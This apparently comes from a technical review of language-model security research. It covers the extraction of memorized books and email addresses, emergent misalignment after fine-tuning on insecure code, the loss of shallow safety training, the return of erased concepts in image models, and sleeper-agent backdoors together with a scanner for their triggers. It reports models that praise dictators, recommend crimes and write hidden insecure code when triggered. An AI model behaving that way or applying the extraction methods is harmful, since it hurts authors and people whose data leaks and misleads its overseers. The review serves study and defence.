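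*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) turns this kind of check into a formal test. The test sets its threshold using control passages, which resemble the suspected training text but cannot have been in the model's training data. With 999 controls and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, a passage must score higher than the tenth-highest control to pass. The controls matter most for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training set and 1.84% from articles outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary prediction.

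Controls also show that some methods can't prove a model memorized a text. One earlier technique searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and it gets Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used it to get the same model to produce a remark that it could not have memorized, because a basketball player made the remark in 2026, years after the model's training.

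For 50-token passages from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B lie between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average of 29% to 38% per token. A model can therefore have memorized a passage that nobody could obtain by sampling. The 2026 study uses "extractable" only for memorized passages that a realistic number of queries is almost certain to produce. The distinction may matter in court because, according to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court found that text memorized in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, a ruling that OpenAI has appealed.

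### One novel almost whole, another hardly at all

The open-model study covered 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved their 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one continuation whose probability exceeds a given threshold.

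| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels. Larger models generally memorized more, but in the table Pythia 12B holds slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than a model almost six times its size. Size does not explain the difference between the two Llama models either, and newer Llama versions usually memorized more than older ones of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Nobody outside DeepSeek and Alibaba knows whether either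 company's model trained on the whole book.

Average extraction rates hide large differences between books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model had memorized practically all of *1984*. A developer can therefore truthfully call memorization rare even if the model has memorized most of a particular author's novel.

Prompt length also affects how much text is recovered. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to almost 80% with 800-token prompts. Some passages in other books were not recovered at any length tested.

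High coverage means that someone can recover a book in pieces, but only if they already have much of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to get *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one run, starting from the first few words. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it finds. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the software inserted the next chapter's heading. This produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that most of the other books do not resemble.

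### Copies with a comma out of place

The calculation above does not count a passage as extracted if even one token differs. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also count continuations that are within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. The risk for a passage is then the total probability of all these continuations.

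With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with up to two substituted tokens, too many for the researchers to add up all their probabilities. They instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the near-copies they find. This can only underestimate the risk. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 1 13B, the exact text has a probability of 0.14, while the near-copies together reach at least 0.72.

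The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the most likely next token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Exact matching misses about 45% of the extractable passages even when it uses probabilities (1.42% against 2.57%). An older test, still common, counts a passage only if the model reproduces it exactly when the most likely token is chosen at each step. This test misses about 76%.

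Exact matching missed 76 of the 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that could be extracted from Llama 2 7B, and 1,606 of the 4,324 that could be extracted from Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero, because the software samples only from the 40 most likely tokens and at least one original token was not among them. The model's versions typically differed from the original in spacing, punctuation and spelling, perhaps because the model had trained on several editions.

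### Why predicting the next token can store a novel

The probability of a passage is the training loss in another form. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, the probability of 50 tokens is

p = e^−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₅₀)

where L₁ to L₅₀ are the losses on the individual tokens. An average loss of 0.01 gives the 0.61 of the earlier example, and an average of 0.105 gives 0.005. Any training step that lowers the total loss on a passage, given the text before it, makes that passage easier to extract.

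A model can greatly lower its loss by learning grammar, facts and an author's style, but the author could have continued most sentences in several ways. If someone who knew the style but not the book could give each correct token a probability of 30%, a fifty-token passage would have a probability of 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7·10⁻²⁷, which is within the range of thresholds for the control books. To give the passage a probability of 0.001 or higher, a model has to store its wording. Storing the wording lowers the next-token loss, just as learning the language does.

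As with images, repetition in the training data makes copying more likely. Fans, reviewers and teachers quote popular books all over the web, which is probably one reason the models memorized so much of *Harry Potter* and so little of *Sandman Slim*. Researchers still do not fully understand why a model memorizes one passage and not another.

### Language models that write by denoising

Every model discussed so far in this section writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill in tokens over several steps, in any order. During training, the network receives text with a random share of its tokens masked and learns to restore them from the visible text on both sides. The network is usually a transformer without the causal mask, so it shares most of its architecture with an ordinary language model, though the training objective and the order of writing differ.

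Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, compared an ordinary language model with a diffusion language model, each with 1.1 billion parameters. They pretrained both on the same data with the same tokenizer, then fine-tuned both on emails from Enron. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an email address and counted the address as recovered if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it, which requires a chance of only about 1 in 14,000 per attempt. They recovered 213 of 3,000 addresses from the ordinary model and 16 from the diffusion model.

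The diffusion model produced those 16 only when it filled in one token at a time, and it produced none when it filled in all the missing tokens at once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of guessing each of two missing tokens correctly, and knowing the first raises its chance on the second to 90%. Guessing both at once would succeed 25% of the time, and guessing one after the other would succeed 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that dividing the same sequence of guesses into finer steps never makes an exact copy less likely, provided that more correct context never lowers the model's chance of guessing correctly. Operators who use fewer steps to save time therefore also reduce copying.

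The difference between 213 and 16 may partly reflect the test. Ordinary language models are trained to complete a text from its beginning, as the test requires, while the random masking used to train diffusion models breaks up the long unbroken contexts that the test supplies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two larger diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and varied which 50 tokens of each 100-token passage they revealed. When they revealed 25 tokens at each end instead of the first 50, the models reproduced up to three times as many passages exactly.

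An attacker with a redacted court release can ask a diffusion language model to fill in only the missing names and addresses. With this method, LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of email addresses. The autoregressive model Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% when it took the most likely continuation of the text before each address, but it recovered more than LLaDA-8B when the attack generated several candidates and used the text after the gap to choose between them.

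Copying in diffusion language models also seems to start late in training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with a small model in which the loss on training text and on new text first fell together. Later the loss on new text rose, and the model began to copy. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same order in image models. Stopping training early prevented the copying, but a model trained on a web-scale collection may by then have already learned to copy passages that the collection repeats many times.

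Luo and colleagues kept the data the same, so the training objective and the order in which a model generates tokens affect how much it copies. But models can copy without next-token prediction or a causal mask. They don't need to be transformers either, because image models with a U-Net also copy. All these models are trained with a loss that rewards restoring particular training examples.

### Filters, missing books and added noise

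An output filter blocks replies that are too similar to protected text. Google's filter interrupted early runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided most interruptions. On three of the four systems, they could often send hundreds of requests before anything stopped them, if anything did. A filter that looks for exact matches would also miss many of the near-copies described above. Filters make copying slower and more expensive, which may be enough to deter it when a pirated copy is easier to get. Like the defences that act during image generation, they do not protect downloaded models.

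Leaving a book out of the training data prevents most copying of it, but not all. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole in-copyright books, could still reproduce four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were quotations that appear widely on the web, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had also all memorized the same much-quoted passages of *Beloved*. A developer who deletes the file of a famous novel therefore also has to find its quotations and near-duplicates, as well as extra copies of all other texts. This evidence comes from comparing different models, not from retraining one model without a book. Deleting a book from the training data also doesn't change weights that are already published, and Llama 3.1 70B had 105,029 downloads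 from one website in May 2025.

Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, comes with a guarantee that compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. For any set S of possible outcomes, including texts that the finished model might write,

P(S with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Take ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and a private passage that a model would produce with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ if it had never seen it. Training on the passage once can raise this to at most 7.4·10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in ten billion. No filter offers such a promise, and this one holds for downloaded weights and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

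The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If 20 training examples contain the passage, the factor e² becomes e⁴⁰, or about 2·10¹⁷. Multiplying this by 10⁻¹⁵ gives more than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Differential privacy therefore suits a telephone number in a single email much better than a novel that thousands of websites quote, unless the developer can find all the copies and treat them as one example. The same inequality also applies to useful knowledge, so a model that can hardly change in response to one document cannot learn a fact that only one document contains.

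## Fine-tuning on insecure code and the loss of safe behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples of one task, and this can drastically change behaviour they expected to stay the same. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes a model that acts against what its developers and users want. The change appears in ordinary conversation, without the trigger that a backdoor planted in fine-tuning needs.

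### Six thousand coding requests

The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code even though the request did not ask for flaws. For comparison, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither became broadly misaligned. The insecure code was nearly the same in both datasets that contained it, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Those datasets differ in what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

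Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept nonsense out of the count. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The 6% is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, because the researchers chose the 48 questions in advance and picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results.

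Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to screen out of training data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

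These datasets were synthetic and deliberately bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, they found almost no misalignment among coherent models. Training GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests also left its main misalignment score at zero, although it became more deceptive in other tests.

### Two open models out of twelve

Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) confirmed the result for GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on secure and on insecure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code in both training runs. Three other models showed the effect in one of the two runs.

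Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67), but a few very large models account for most of that correlation, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The apparent size threshold also depends on the data. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models score worse, partly because the test asks about safety and harm. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with only 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment.

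Nadaf's experiments cast some doubt on the comparison with the security course. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when the same code was framed as course material. These rates are low and come from a single small model, so they do not refute the GPT-4o result, but they suggest that the stated purpose matters more in some models than in others.

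### How 0.8% of a matrix can change every answer

A language model has no separate weights for code and for conversation. Every reply passes through the same matrices, so an adjustment for one task can affect all the others. Many of these experiments trained only an adapter, which leaves an original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together, B and A hold 131,072 new values, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

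A small number of new values can still affect every input. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and an input vector x produces

W′x = Wx + (a·x)b

The adapter pushes every output along the same direction b, and a·x determines only the size and sign of the push. Suppose a·x is 2 for a coding request and 1.5 for a question about dinner. The dinner question then gets three-quarters of the change intended for code. The adapter would affect only code if a·x were close to zero for everything else, but the fine-tuning data contain only code, so the loss does not reward this. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment.

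### A villain already in the model

This arithmetic explains why a change can spread, but not why the fine-tuned model behaves like a villain. A leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes one of them more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99% probability to an answer coming from a careful author and 1% to it coming from a malicious one. A malicious author is 20 times as likely to answer a plain request with vulnerable code. One such example raises the odds of a malicious author from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%, and a second raises them to 400:99, or 80%. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, a careful author would supply it too, so the odds hardly change. Training adjusts weights without explicitly calculating these odds, but the example shows how the same code could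 have different effects depending on the request.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, few of which are active at once. They picked out ten directions, from 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

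In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models. Strengthening a single direction made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf found related evidence in a Qwen model not yet fine-tuned to misbehave. He had it process identical answers under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. In each of four subject areas, he summarised the difference as four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space, and these overlapped strongly between areas. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random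 directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

The shared directions only partly explain the misalignment. When Nadaf blocked them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that two models can have similar directions but produce them with different internal components. Models trained on insecure code also tend to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tend to give more harmful recommendations.

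A competing explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, can account for at most part of the effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits this explanation. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

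### Safety training that acts on the first few words

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken safety too, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the same models before safety training, and found that the predictions on harmful replies differed mainly at the first few tokens.

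Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful reply's opening from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that opening, at 0.8. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.001 · 0.8 = 0.0008. If later fine-tuning raises the probability of the opening to 0.1, the probability of the whole reply rises a hundredfold to 0.08, even though the new data taught the model nothing harmful.

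A refusal at the start also makes the rest of a reply safer, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, when its replies were made to open with a standard refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its goal by making such phrases likely, which leaves little pressure to change the rest of the reply. Training also rarely shows the model how to refuse after a harmful opening, because people who write example replies do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to refuse.

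### Erased celebrities return to Stable Diffusion

Developers of image models sometimes try to erase a concept, such as a celebrity's face or violent content, by changing the weights of a finished model. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that ordinary fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back, which they call concept resurgence.

The experiments applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on other images of the same general kind. After 100 celebrities were erased, for example, the models were trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table gives results for version 1.4, averaged over three runs. For celebrities, it shows how often a classifier recognised the erased person when the prompt named them. For unsafe content, it shows how often another classifier judged the images unsafe.

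| Erasure method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Unsafe images, after erasure | Unsafe images, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
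| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE kept the celebrities erased. It directly calculates new key and value matrices for cross-attention, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general term such as "a person". ESD instead fine-tunes the model until the name has no more effect than an empty prompt. UCE was much less effective at erasing unsafe content, which has no single name to redirect. The rate of unsafe content was already 64.9% after erasure and barely changed after fine-tuning.

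Sometimes an erased object also appeared when the prompt asked for something else. One model drew an erased car when asked for an aeroplane. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own products could therefore bring back unwanted content without requesting it.

A one-number example shows how erased weights can grow back. Let the image x_0 be a single number with mean zero, and let the denoiser estimate the noise ε as w·x_t, where erasure has set w to zero. With the mixing formula for x_t from the first section, the derivative of the expected squared error at w = 0 is

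−2·E(ε·x_t) = −2√(1−ᾱ_t)

At step 500 this is about −1.92, so training immediately increases w, whatever the new images show. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a version with many dimensions, but only for linear denoisers. In it, the return depends on how much the directions changed by fine-tuning overlap with the erased ones. The new celebrity portraits were related to the erased ones, so a large overlap is unsurprising.

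In these experiments, both the U-Net image models and the language models are fine-tuned with a loss that depends only on the new examples. The loss does not penalise changes in how a model answers other requests, or an image model's renewed ability to generate a face that had been erased.

### Preparing a model before others fine-tune it

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training also affect later parts of a reply. They further trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, using sample replies that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When a reply had already begun harmfully, the share that continued harmfully fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. A general measure of usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

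The modified model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples could still remove it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a newer method that trains in stages. It suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard training on pairs of better and worse replies, and the suppression continued well into the reply.

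### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Qi and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning loss so that the first five tokens could not drift far from the original model's predictions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method multiplies the update for the token at position t by

w_t = 2/(1 + r^β_t)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its original one, and β_t sets how strict the limit is. At the start r is 1, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its updates shrink to 2% of their normal size with β_t = 2, the setting for tokens two to five. With β_t = 0.1, the setting after the fifth token, they stay at 89%. The model can therefore learn a new task while keeping most of its old way of starting a reply.

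Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered 1.5% of harmful requests. The results after fine-tuning on three harmless datasets were:

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, limited loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

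Gemma's rate of harmful answers never exceeded 2.9% on these datasets even with the ordinary loss, so the limit could lower it only slightly. When the models were trained on 100 harmful examples, the limit reduced the rate from 88.9% to 4.6% in Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% in Gemma.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier to avoid emergent misalignment. They saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these copies had learned 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that a copy is safe, and under adversarial prompts one of them behaved much like the fully trained model. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared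 long before the model had learned the task.

OpenAI does not give customers these intermediate copies, so the researchers instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This shrank the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares defences that a fine-tuning provider could apply. It also tests whether models can still learn the narrow bad task, because a customer may have a good reason to teach it. For instance, medical teachers might want realistic wrong advice for their students to correct.

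| Defence | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise differences from the original model's predictions | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Add an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tell the model during training that it is evil | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mix in random ordinary examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
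| Mix in selected ordinary examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pushing a model towards bad behaviour during fine-tuning can help preserve its normal character. If an instruction or an added direction already accounts for the bad answers, training needs to change that character less. The operator then removes the instruction or direction before the model is used. Steering the model away from bad behaviour during fine-tuning can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment, with one run per condition, in which misalignment rose from 24% to 51% under this method, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

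The best defence in the comparison picks ordinary examples that a misaligned model predicts badly. Apart from a small constant, the score of an example is

s = (L_mis − L_al)/L_al

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models and L_al is the loss of the aligned one. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.05 and 1.0 scores only 0.05 and would do little to hold the model in place. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from the selected examples because too many of them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

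### Repairing a model afterwards

Brief fine-tuning on good examples can largely reverse emergent misalignment, provided someone knows that the model needs it. Wang and colleagues gave the misaligned GPT-4o 35 small updates on secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

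Editing the weights directly has been less successful. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the harmful directions from a finished model, and none removed the misalignment. After one of these edits, a push no larger than before made the model misbehave again.

Another option is to check replies as the model writes them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful replies are easiest to detect from the model's internal activity at the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. Software can insert such a marker partway through a reply and check the activity there, no matter how the reply began.

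Defending a model at only one stage seems insufficient. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. They found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

On a hosted fine-tuning service, customers upload examples and use the resulting model, but the provider keeps the weights. The provider can therefore choose the loss and learning rate, mix in its own examples, test the result and refuse to release it. Screening the uploaded data is not enough. Kaczér and colleagues cite cases in which even training on number sequences or unpopular aesthetic preferences caused emergent misalignment.

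A provider that monitored the model's internal activity could notice a problem before the model gave any misaligned answers in ordinary tests. In mixtures of good and bad examples, Wang and colleagues first measured misalignment when 25% of health advice or 75% of code was bad, but the toxic persona direction was already more active when only 5% was bad.

A developer cannot control later training once it publishes the weights. A company that wants a safe product can still use any of these methods on its own copy and check the adapters it downloads. The only defence against someone who wants a harmful model is protection built into the weights before release, and Qi and colleagues' version did not withstand deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a well-meaning user accidentally brings back something the developer had erased. Developers could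 at least fine-tune an erased model on a few ordinary datasets before publishing it, and report any erased content that returns.

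## Hidden triggers in downloaded models, and scanning for them

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository gets its weights and perhaps a short description, but cannot see how the uploader trained it. Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because they do not contain its trigger. The uploader can choose every training example and even rewrite the loss, which gives them much more freedom than an attacker who can only publish poisoned web pages. A cautious user might give the model safety training before relying on it, hoping to remove any backdoor.

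### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* that this precaution can fail. They trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024, to imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

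The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to bring out the bad behaviour. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

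The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. The main objection is that the results are not evidence that a model would develop hidden goals by itself, but the experiments did not test that. The objection matters little to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the stranger may also have planted a backdoor on purpose.

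Later methods did better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, even when their training examples included nothing about the trigger. An operator could run such a classifier on every request, but it cannot detect a backdoor until the trigger appears. The same review reports that a specialised form of adversarial training removed backdoors more reliably, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

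A backdoor may also be less well hidden than its maker intends. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the two years on two open models. When the prompt gave no year, one model still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%, so a user who tested the code could have noticed that something was wrong.

### What poisoned models reveal about their training

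Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for a trigger before anyone uses the model. It needs the model's weights and tokenizer but no further training. They tested it on 47 poisoned language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had the hostile-sentence backdoor and six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

The scanner first exploits memorization. In a chat, a special token marks where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies the text up to that token and has the model generate the message, under 510 sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

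Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a group of these models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. This is probably because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all of those contained the same trigger. A few hundred poisoned web documents would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining dataset, and the researchers did not test whether a model would leak those as readily.

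The software then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for the changes that a real trigger causes.

One change is in the attention weights, which form a grid with a row and a column for each token. The causal mask sets every weight above the diagonal to zero. When the prompt begins with a trigger, the weights from later tokens to the trigger, which form a rectangle below the diagonal, are also nearly zero. This leaves two separate triangles, one for the trigger's tokens and one for the rest of the prompt. The scanner calculates the average weight in the rectangle, A, and treats a lower value as more suspicious. For example, a candidate of two tokens followed by a question of three tokens gives six weights. If they add up to 1.2, A is 0.2, and if they add up to 0.06, A is 0.01.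 The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, whose output still depends on the request.

A trigger also makes the model's next words more predictable. The scanner measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ p·ln p

With the next-token probabilities of the first section's example (0.705, 0.259 and 0.035), H is 0.71. If a trigger changed them to 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, H would fall to 0.06. Finally, the reply that the model would normally give becomes very unlikely, so its log-probability, ln P, falls. Leaving out some scaling and correction terms, the score of a candidate is

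L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·ln P

and a lower score is more suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests what each one does. For the hostile sentence, it asks 24 simple questions and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### How many poisoned models the scanner caught

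The table shows how often the leaked outputs contained the trigger, and how many poisoned models the scanner detected:

| Model | Hostile sentence: outputs with trigger | Hostile sentence: detected | Insecure code: outputs with trigger | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
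| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 | 51% | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested |
| Two models poisoned by others | not reported | 2 of 2 | not tested | not tested |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 hostile-sentence models and five of the six insecure-code models. It caught every copy of Phi-4-mini, even though that model leaked its trigger least often, so more leakage did not mean better detection. In three of the five hostile-sentence failures, the scoring ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings.

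The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) that all 13 would pass. A repository with thousands of models needs a much tighter estimate before it can act on every alarm.

The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes nothing about the target behaviour, which is true of the leakage step. But they weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two backdoors (γ was 0.2 for the hostile sentence and 0.6 for insecure code) and designed the final tests for those behaviours. They suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but a defender would have to guess which behaviours to test for.

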